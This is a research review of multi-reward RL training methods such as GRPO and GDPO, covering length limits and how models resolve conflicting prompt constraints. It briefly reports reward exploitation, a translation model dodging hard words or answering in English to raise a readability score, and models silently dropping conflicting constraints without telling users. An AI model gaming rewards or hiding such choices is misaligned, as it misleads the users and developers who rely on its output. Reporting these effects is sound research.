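GRPO reinforces short wrong answers as strongly as long correct ones. GDPO reinforces the long correct answers more, because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group and a rarer success gets a larger normalised score.

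The same property can work against correctness later, once nearly every answer is short. Suppose seven of eight answers are within the limit, four are correct, and the overlong answer is one of those four. Under GRPO, that answer and the short wrong ones all get an advantage of −0.72. Under GDPO, the overlong correct answer gets −1.54, while the short wrong ones get −0.58. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that, under GRPO, a correct answer can have a negative advantage when training adds other rewards to correctness.

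GDPO also does not solve the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong, where length still produces advantages of ±0.94. Reducing the weight on length to 0.25 shrinks these advantages to ±0.23, but correctness still provides no opposing signal.

Separately normalised rewards can also cancel. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three answers where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each answer zero advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. They write that GDPO would give the answers non-zero advantages, but under their formula each answer's two normalised rewards add up to zero.

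*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses cancellation by dropping answers whose rewards point in opposite directions. This can discard good answers. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied that filter to a task in which models call external software tools. Of the dropped answers, 23% matched the correct tool calls exactly with two rewards, and 27% with three. The *GPDPO* method recovers some of the information lost from dropped answers by comparing pairs in which one answer is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one.

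### What a 4,000-token limit cost

Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps. They then tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens. The hardest benchmark was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students.

Before training, 85.6% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME answers exceeded 4,000 tokens, and 55.4% were correct. After GRPO with equal weights, only 2.1% were too long, but accuracy had fallen to 50.2%. GRPO also lowered the other two models' AIME accuracy, from 29.8% to 23.1% and from 63.7% to 54.6%.

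On the other four benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1-7B became slightly more accurate while writing far fewer overlong answers. On AMC, an easier competition, overlong answers fell from 57.2% to 0.6% and accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.8%. The length limit therefore seems to have conflicted with correctness mainly on problems that needed long reasoning.

Liu and colleagues next varied the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a *conditional* length reward, which they gave to a short answer only if it was correct. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens.

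| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Cutting the weight of the ordinary length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the correctness and length rewards. For GRPO, the cancellation in all-wrong groups is a more specific explanation. For GDPO, a weaker push towards short answers may still work over 500 steps if little opposes it.

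The conditional reward removes the incentive to write short wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all now earn zero, so the model learns nothing about length from that group. Changing the weight also has a clearer effect, at least under GRPO, where the share of overlong answers rises steadily as the weight falls.

How much the condition helped depended on the training method. GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy, higher than the original model, with 12.3% of answers too long. This suggests that most of the shortening did not require losing accuracy. Under GRPO at full weight, the condition raised accuracy to 53.3% but left 29.2% of answers too long. The ordinary reward at a weight of 0.25 gave the same accuracy with 4.9% too long, so the condition had no benefit in that comparison.

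Small differences in the table are unreliable. On a test of 30 problems, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for mathematics.

The 4,000-token limit came from the trainer's reward, not from a user's request. These runs show how training can give one requirement priority over another, but they don't measure how a model trades off a length limit in its prompt against the task, which Yuan and colleagues measured with their word limits. A model trained this way may write short solutions even when a user wants a long one. To connect the training result to limits given in prompts, researchers would need to state different limits in the prompt and measure both compliance and correctness.

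### A second test of the same rewards

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same two rewards and the same limit on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with three training runs per method. With up to 8,192 tokens per answer, the original model averaged 65.5% on five benchmarks. GRPO lowered this to 60.7% and GDPO to 59.4%. Accuracy fell again, but this time GDPO had no advantage over GRPO. The runs were shorter, at 100 steps, which may explain some of the difference.

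Fang and colleagues' own methods compare lengths only among the correct answers in a group, and wrong answers get no length score. All four versions they tested kept accuracy between 65.5% and 66.7%, while shortening the average answer from 3,165 tokens to between 2,400 and 2,554. One version just added the updates from the two rewards and still averaged 66.0%, so most of the protection against lost accuracy probably came from restricting the length comparison to correct answers. The methods also differ from GRPO in how they limit each update, so comparing them with GRPO doesn't completely isolate the effect of that restriction.

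Whether the shorter answers count as a loss depends on how many tokens the model may use:

| Maximum tokens per answer | Original model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| 4,096 | 53.7% | 60.4% |
| 8,192 | 65.5% | 60.7% |

The GRPO-trained model solved more problems under a tight limit because it finished more answers before reaching it. It did worse only when the limit left room for longer reasoning, which the model had largely stopped doing.

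### When the format loses

Training doesn't always favor the reward for form. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked whether the answer had the required sections in the right order. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 measured how closely the tool calls matched the correct ones. The results are averages over five training runs.

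| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The GRPO variant that skips the division improved at choosing tools almost as much as ordinary GRPO did, but it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and don't test for a more specific cause.

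One plausible cause is that the correctness reward can vary by six points within a group and the format reward by only one. Ordinary GRPO rescales every group, so a group whose answers differ only in format produces an update as large as any other. Without the rescaling, groups with large differences in correctness dominate the training. The correct format was also rare at first, and at a rate of 4.7%, about 82% of groups of four answers would contain no example of it to reinforce.

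### The reward that varies more

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already shown mathematically how a reward's spread affects its influence. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between reward $i$ and GRPO's advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. Suppose a quality score for vaccine explanations has a standard deviation of 2, and half the answers pass the word limit, which gives the check a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality then has a correlation of 0.97 with the advantage and the check has one of 0.24, even though both have a weight of 1. The word limit loses influence because of the scale of the quality score, whatever the developer intended.

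The relative influence of the two rewards can also shift during training. Once nearly every answer passes the length check, the length reward hardly varies, so the correctness reward can dominate again. This fits the mathematics runs, in which correctness began to recover after the length reward had reached its maximum.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately, as GDPO later did, but without GDPO's final rescaling across the batch. If there are two uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their scales.

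Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for how easy the Japanese was to read. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama 3.2 3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and in one example it answered in English. An LLM judge preferred its translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

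Translation into Chinese had the same problem. The share of answers not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues penalised answers in the wrong language, GRPO's share fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the damage therefore came from a reward that the model could exploit, and fixing the reward worked almost as well as changing the training method.

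Their third experiment paired a reward model that tends to score long answers higher with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. Under GRPO, the preference reward dominated, and Qwen2.5-3B's preference score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, hardly different from the original model's. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but training achieved very little. Giving two rewards equal influence keeps one from dominating, but it doesn't help the model find answers that satisfy both.

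Developers may not want the rewards to have equal influence, either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a training log, describes tests of four versions of separate normalisation. None beat the team's existing method, which gave secondary rewards only under certain conditions, and the team concluded that secondary rewards should depend on correctness. This is weak evidence, since one of the four versions also had such conditions and learned nothing, and another crashed or became unstable.

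### Shortening open-ended answers

A conditional reward needs a clear test of success. An explanation of vaccines, for example, has no single correct answer, and better and worse versions may get similar scores. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, show that a length bonus can then easily overturn a judgement about quality.

Suppose four explanations score 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56 for quality. The mean is 0.59, so training encourages the first two. If the two weaker explanations are also the shortest and each earns a bonus of 0.1 for brevity, the mean rises to 0.64. Training now discourages the two better explanations, although their rewards haven't changed.

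Weng and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur under GR³, an existing method that divides each answer's quality reward by a number that grows with the answer's length. Across three sources of quality scores, GR³ reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers on average. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, the figure was 0.3%, because the gap between 0 and 1 is too large for a modest length adjustment to overturn.

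Their alternative, QGLAS, computes the advantage from quality alone and then adds a bonus for brevity:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i^{\text{quality}} + \lambda h_i$$

The term $h_i$ is positive only if the answer has a positive quality advantage and is shorter than the average for such answers. Brevity can therefore strengthen the encouragement of a good answer but can't make up for poor quality, and a long answer of above-average quality keeps its positive advantage. The strength $\lambda$ increases when the good answers are close in quality and decreases when they are far apart.

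For the main comparison, Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. Compared with training on quality alone, all the methods made answers about a third shorter, counting any written reasoning. QGLAS kept 102.0% of the average quality gain on Qwen3-4B and 98.4% on GLM-4.7-Flash, while GR³ kept 75.5% and 70.2%.

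The reversals explain only part of that difference. When Weng and colleagues corrected only the reversed advantages in GR³, Qwen3-4B kept 80.0% to 86.8% of the gain. When they used the rules of QGLAS with a fixed bonus strength, the model kept 82.0%, even though no advantage changed sign. Preserving the direction of training and adjusting the strength of the bonus both seem to matter.

The average also hides a loss in constraint satisfaction. One of its three parts is the strict score on IFBench, but most of the improvement came from creative writing. Training on quality alone, with no reward for brevity, lowered the IFBench score from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash. QGLAS lowered the scores by only about another point.

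The source of the quality reward made a clear difference. Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B again with two other rewards and no length bonus. The first row shows the base model's scores.

| Quality reward | IFBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29.2 | 16.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 26.9 | 48.2 |
| Language model applying a rubric | 33.1 | 28.9 |
| Language model giving an overall score | 32.9 | 23.5 |

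The Skywork reward model produced by far the largest gain in creative writing and was the only reward that lowered constraint satisfaction. The starting model, prompts and training method were the same for every reward, so this is fairly direct evidence that a learned preference reward can make a model worse at following constraints. The strict scores don't distinguish broken constraints in the body of an answer from failures caused by an added opening line. Skywork had scored highest on Precise IF, which tests whether reward models detect a broken constraint, but training on its scores reduced compliance.

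## Prompts whose constraints cannot all be met

If a prompt bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone", even a perfectly skilled model has to break one constraint. Which one it breaks is evidence of its priorities, as long as it can meet each constraint on its own.

The constraints in these prompts conflict with each other rather than with the request. The main studies of such prompts don't rate how well the answers handle the request, but they can still show whether models have stable priorities that training might have created.

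### Three regularities in what models drop

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, a study by Mariya Vasileva, uses 36 types of constraint, each with its own verifier. Vasileva designed 19 contradictions and combined each with three topics to make 57 of the 444 impossible prompts. The other 390 or so contain long lists of constraints that cannot all hold at once.

Vasileva reports three regularities from the designed contradictions:

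- *Including something concrete beats avoiding something abstract.* Models include the required words and break a ban on a letter that those words contain.
- *Prohibition beats requirement.* Models obey a ban on digits and fail to supply the numbers or equations that the prompt also demands.
- *Natural prose beats imposed structure.* Models alternate short and long sentences, which resembles ordinary writing, and ignore demands for stricter patterns of sentence length.

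In the table, "met alone" is the share of answers that met a constraint when it was the only one in the prompt. The last two columns give this share for the constraint that models kept more often, then for the one they dropped.

| Kept more often | Dropped more often | Met alone | Met in the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | Avoid a letter that those words contain | 98%, 47% | 73–100%, 0–7% |
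| Use no digits | Include whole numbers with a given total | 99%, 49% | 84–91%, 0% |
| Use no digits | Include a set number of different numbers, as digits | 99%, 52% | 84–91%, 0% |
| Use no digits | Include correct equations of the form X + Y = Z | 99%, 88% | 84–91%, 4% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | Make sentences steadily longer (or steadily shorter) | 87%, 52% | 56%, 7% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | Make each sentence longer than the previous two combined | 87%, 64% | 56%, 0% |

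Under the first rule, models meet a requirement and break a ban. Under the second they do the opposite, so they don't generally prioritize either kind of constraint.

The first rule has the best support. If a model picked one of the two constraints at random and then met it as often as it does alone, the required words would appear in about 49% of answers and the letter ban would hold in about 24%. In fact, the words appeared in at least 73% and the ban held in at most 7%. The pattern also held when Vasileva hid the contradiction among two to six compatible constraints. But writing "telephone" breaks the ban in only one word, while obeying the ban means leaving the required word out. Models may be choosing the smaller violation, and a pass-or-fail check can't show whether they avoided "e" everywhere else.

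The second rule is weaker because the ban on digits comes with an instruction to write numbers as words. If a prompt asks for three whole numbers that add up to twelve, a model that writes "three, four and five" has arguably met both constraints. The verifier checks only for digits, so it records a pass on the ban and a fail on the numbers. Only the constraint that explicitly requires digits clearly contradicts the ban.

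One of the sentence patterns isn't strictly impossible either. An answer with one short sentence and then one long one both alternates and gets steadily longer, and Vasileva's audit found six such answers. She calls the three rules deterministic, which is too strong for this one, since even the alternating pattern failed in 44% of answers.

### Whether models keep the constraint that took more planning

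Two more contradictory prompts led Vasileva to an explanation. In the first, the model had to rank six animals from a set of comparisons without using the letter "r", although every animal's name contained it (rabbit, raccoon, raven, rooster, ram and robin). The ranking was correct in 33% of answers, and 7% avoided the letter. In the second, the model had to begin each sentence with the last word of the previous one, without using any word twice. The sentences were linked correctly in 62% of answers, and 2% avoided repeating a word.

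This surprised Vasileva because compliance with the ranking and linked-sentence constraints drops sharply when she adds more constraints to a prompt, while compliance with the letter ban barely drops. She suggests that the model may commit computation to the constraint that needs more planning, then favor that constraint because of the computation already committed. She cautions that each result comes from only three prompts and needs replication.

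A simpler explanation, that models keep the easier constraint, fits better. In all eight contradictions, they kept the one they met more often when it was the only constraint in the prompt. For example, they met the ranking 65% of the time on its own and the letter ban 47%. For linked sentences and unrepeated words, the figures were 86% and 47%.

The planning account also fails on some of the other contradictions. Choosing numbers that add up to a given total takes more planning than leaving out digits, and making each sentence longer than the previous two takes more planning than alternating short and long ones. In both cases, models dropped the constraint that needed more planning.

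The ranking result is also weak evidence of any priority. The 15 models gave 45 answers to the three prompts. About 15 answers ranked the animals correctly, 3 avoided the letter, and the other 27 or so did neither. Some of those may have been refusals. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro often declined when they failed a letter ban, and a refusal that explains the ban can contain the forbidden letter.

A model may settle which of two conflicting constraints to follow before it starts writing. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied 41 pairs of conflicting constraints, with one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The classifier predicted which constraint would win with 97% accuracy,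 weighting both outcomes equally. If the same holds for Vasileva's contradictions, effort spent on a constraint while writing the answer doesn't explain why models keep it. A model that reasons first could still become committed to a constraint through effort spent on it during reasoning.

Vasileva also had three models plan before writing, but only on prompts whose constraints could all be met, and planning didn't consistently help. A better test of her explanation would pair constraints that models meet equally often when each is given alone but that need different amounts of planning.

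On the prompts with long lists, she describes a second pattern, in which models drop the hardest constraints first. Models obeyed a ban on a single word in 90% to 100% of answers but met an exact character count in at most 7%. If models simply keep the constraints they find easy, that would explain both patterns. They may not be sacrificing the character count at all, because they met it at most 15% of the time even on prompts whose constraints could all be met.

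### Leanings towards certain constraints

If models also favour one of two constraints that they follow equally well, ease can't fully explain their choice. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by using constraints that models usually follow. The researchers added six pairs of contradictory constraints to 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. One version put the task and both constraints in a single message, tried the constraints in both orders, and averaged the results so that order would not affect them.

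For each pair, they computed

$$\text{bias} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is the share of answers that met only the first constraint and $R_2$ the share that met only the second. A bias of 0 means that the model followed both equally often, and a bias of 0.5 means that it followed the first three times as often as the second. Many of the measured biases were larger than 0.5.

All six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to favour lowercase over capitals, at least ten sentences over fewer than five, and leaving out the keywords "awesome" and "need" over including them. The last preference is further evidence that models don't always favour a concrete inclusion. Those two words are easy to avoid, whereas avoiding a common letter affects every sentence.

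Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both favoured ten sentences over five, but they differed when the choice was between at least 300 words and fewer than 50. Llama strongly favoured the longer answer and Qwen the shorter one. The preference for ten sentences resembles the bias toward long answers that preference training can produce, but a general bias of that kind should have pushed both choices the same way.

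Some of these leanings may still reflect differences in skill. Depending on the model, answers to the simple prompts met a constraint 80% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. But Geng and colleagues report only averages across the six pairs, so one constraint in a pair could have been noticeably easier than the other.

The results of Balp-Straffon and colleagues are harder to explain that way. Every model in their study averaged above 94% compliance when given one constraint at a time. But when the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96%. Differences that large must come mostly from which instruction each model prioritizes.

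Factors other than an instruction's source also affected whether the model followed it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a second classifier given only the conflicting constraints, which side each was on and how the prompt introduced them predicted with 80% accuracy which constraint the model would follow. The model therefore treated some constraints quite differently from others, even though it could follow nearly all of them.

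### Order in the prompt

When two constraints conflict, their positions can also determine which one the model follows. *ConInstruct* began with 100 requests, and GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted the existing ones, and human annotators corrected them. In one example, an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

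To test the effect of order, the team placed the new constraint before or after the one it contradicted. Models were more likely to follow either constraint when it came second. The test covered conflicts over content, keywords and phrases but not length, so it doesn't show whether models would be more likely to follow a word limit if it were moved to the end of a prompt. Models also met length constraints least often even without a conflict, so a dropped length limit is weaker evidence of low priority than a dropped keyword.

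Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found the opposite. They gave 14 open models contradictory one-line instructions, such as two ways of capitalising the field names in a data file. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first one only 23% to 63% of the time. These figures exclude answers that followed neither instruction.

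The position of the request may explain part of the disagreement. In *ConInstruct*, the request generally comes first, so a later constraint can read as a correction to it. Laddha and colleagues saw a related effect in the Qwen 3 models, which followed the later line 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both lines came before the task. The two studies also used different models and kinds of instruction. It is not safe to assume that models generally follow either the first or the last instruction.

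Vasileva shuffled the constraints in her solvable prompts and found that position explained less than 1% of the variation in compliance. Position could matter more in her impossible prompts, where the model has to choose which constraints to break.

Users often won't learn that the model has chosen between conflicting constraints. In *ConInstruct*, when a prompt contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time, although it was good at spotting conflicts when asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed them out in 45% of cases. Telling GPT-4o to check for conflicts and ask for clarification made it ask for 96% of prompts with a conflict, but also for 40% of prompts without one.

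### What these choices say about training

None of these results shows that preference training or IF-RLVR created the priorities. Showing this would require testing the same model on contradictory prompts before and after the training, and no such comparison appears to have been published.

The closest experiment is a small one by Geng and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey whichever constraint had priority, using four of their six types of conflict, and tested it on the other two. This shows that training can change which constraint a model follows, but the improvement was inconsistent across types of conflict, even though the tasks were the same in training and testing. The experiment doesn't show what happens when training doesn't include priorities.

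Other work also trains models directly on conflicting instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of answers to conflicting prompts, and *HIPO* (2026) compares DPO with reinforcement learning when system prompts and user requests disagree. Both aim to make models prioritize instructions by the rank of their source. Success would show that developers can teach a priority on purpose, but not whether ordinary preference pairs or verifiers create one by accident.

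Comparisons between developers are suggestive at best. Vasileva found that refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable prompts, but less than 1% of failures for the Llama models and Grok 4.1. She attributes the difference to RLHF, but these models also differ in pretraining data, size and design.

Suppose a prompt contains two contradictory constraints worth one point each, and a model samples eight answers. Five meet the first constraint, one meets the second and two meet neither. GRPO gives each of the six partly compliant answers an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two −1.73. Because the two constraints earn the same reward, the trained model would still favour the first by five to one, according to the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all eight answers would score zero, so the model would learn nothing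 from the prompt.

IF-RLVR on such prompts would therefore preserve the model's existing leaning rather than create a new one. In practice, developers try to keep contradictory constraints out of training, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with their dictionary of conflicts. Any effect on the model's priorities would then have to come indirectly, from training on prompts whose constraints can all be met.

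Training can indirectly affect which constraints a model drops by making some easier to meet than others. Pyatkin and colleagues' training improved Tülu 3 far more on word-level constraints than on counting. If models keep the constraints they find easy, the trained model should drop word-level constraints less often when they conflict with counting constraints. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) points to a related problem, a bias in what a model explores during training when one prompt mixes easy and hard instructions. If the model learns mostly from the easy ones, training would widen the existing gap in difficulty.

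Training with verifiers might also discourage a model from pointing out a conflict, because a sentence explaining that the prompt contradicts itself earns no points and can break a word limit or a letter ban. Preference training could encourage or discourage such explanations, depending on whether judges like being told about the problem or would rather have an answer. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

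Three other explanations could account for the same choices without any contribution from preference training or IF-RLVR:

- *Pretraining habits.* Most text is in lowercase, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this is why every model preferred it. Later training may strengthen such habits. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiers mostly makes a model's existing behaviours more frequent, and that it can settle on one of the output formats seen in pretraining.
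- *Position.* The order of the constraints changes the winner, and the direction of the effect depends on the model and the layout of the prompt. Results from a single order can therefore look like a preference for one constraint.
- *Difficulty.* Models kept the easier constraint in every contradiction that Vasileva describes in detail. This explanation overlaps with training, since training changes what a model finds easy.

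Researchers could separate these explanations by testing checkpoints from successive stages of training, such as those of Olmo 3. They could choose pairs of conflicting constraints, each of which the model meets almost every time on its own at every stage, present them in both orders, and count the answers that meet neither. If the model already tended to meet one constraint over the other before preference training, that would point to pretraining or the first round of fine-tuning. If the tendency appeared only after DPO or IF-RLVR, while compliance with each constraint alone stayed the same, it would be the first direct evidence that this training had changed the model's priorities.
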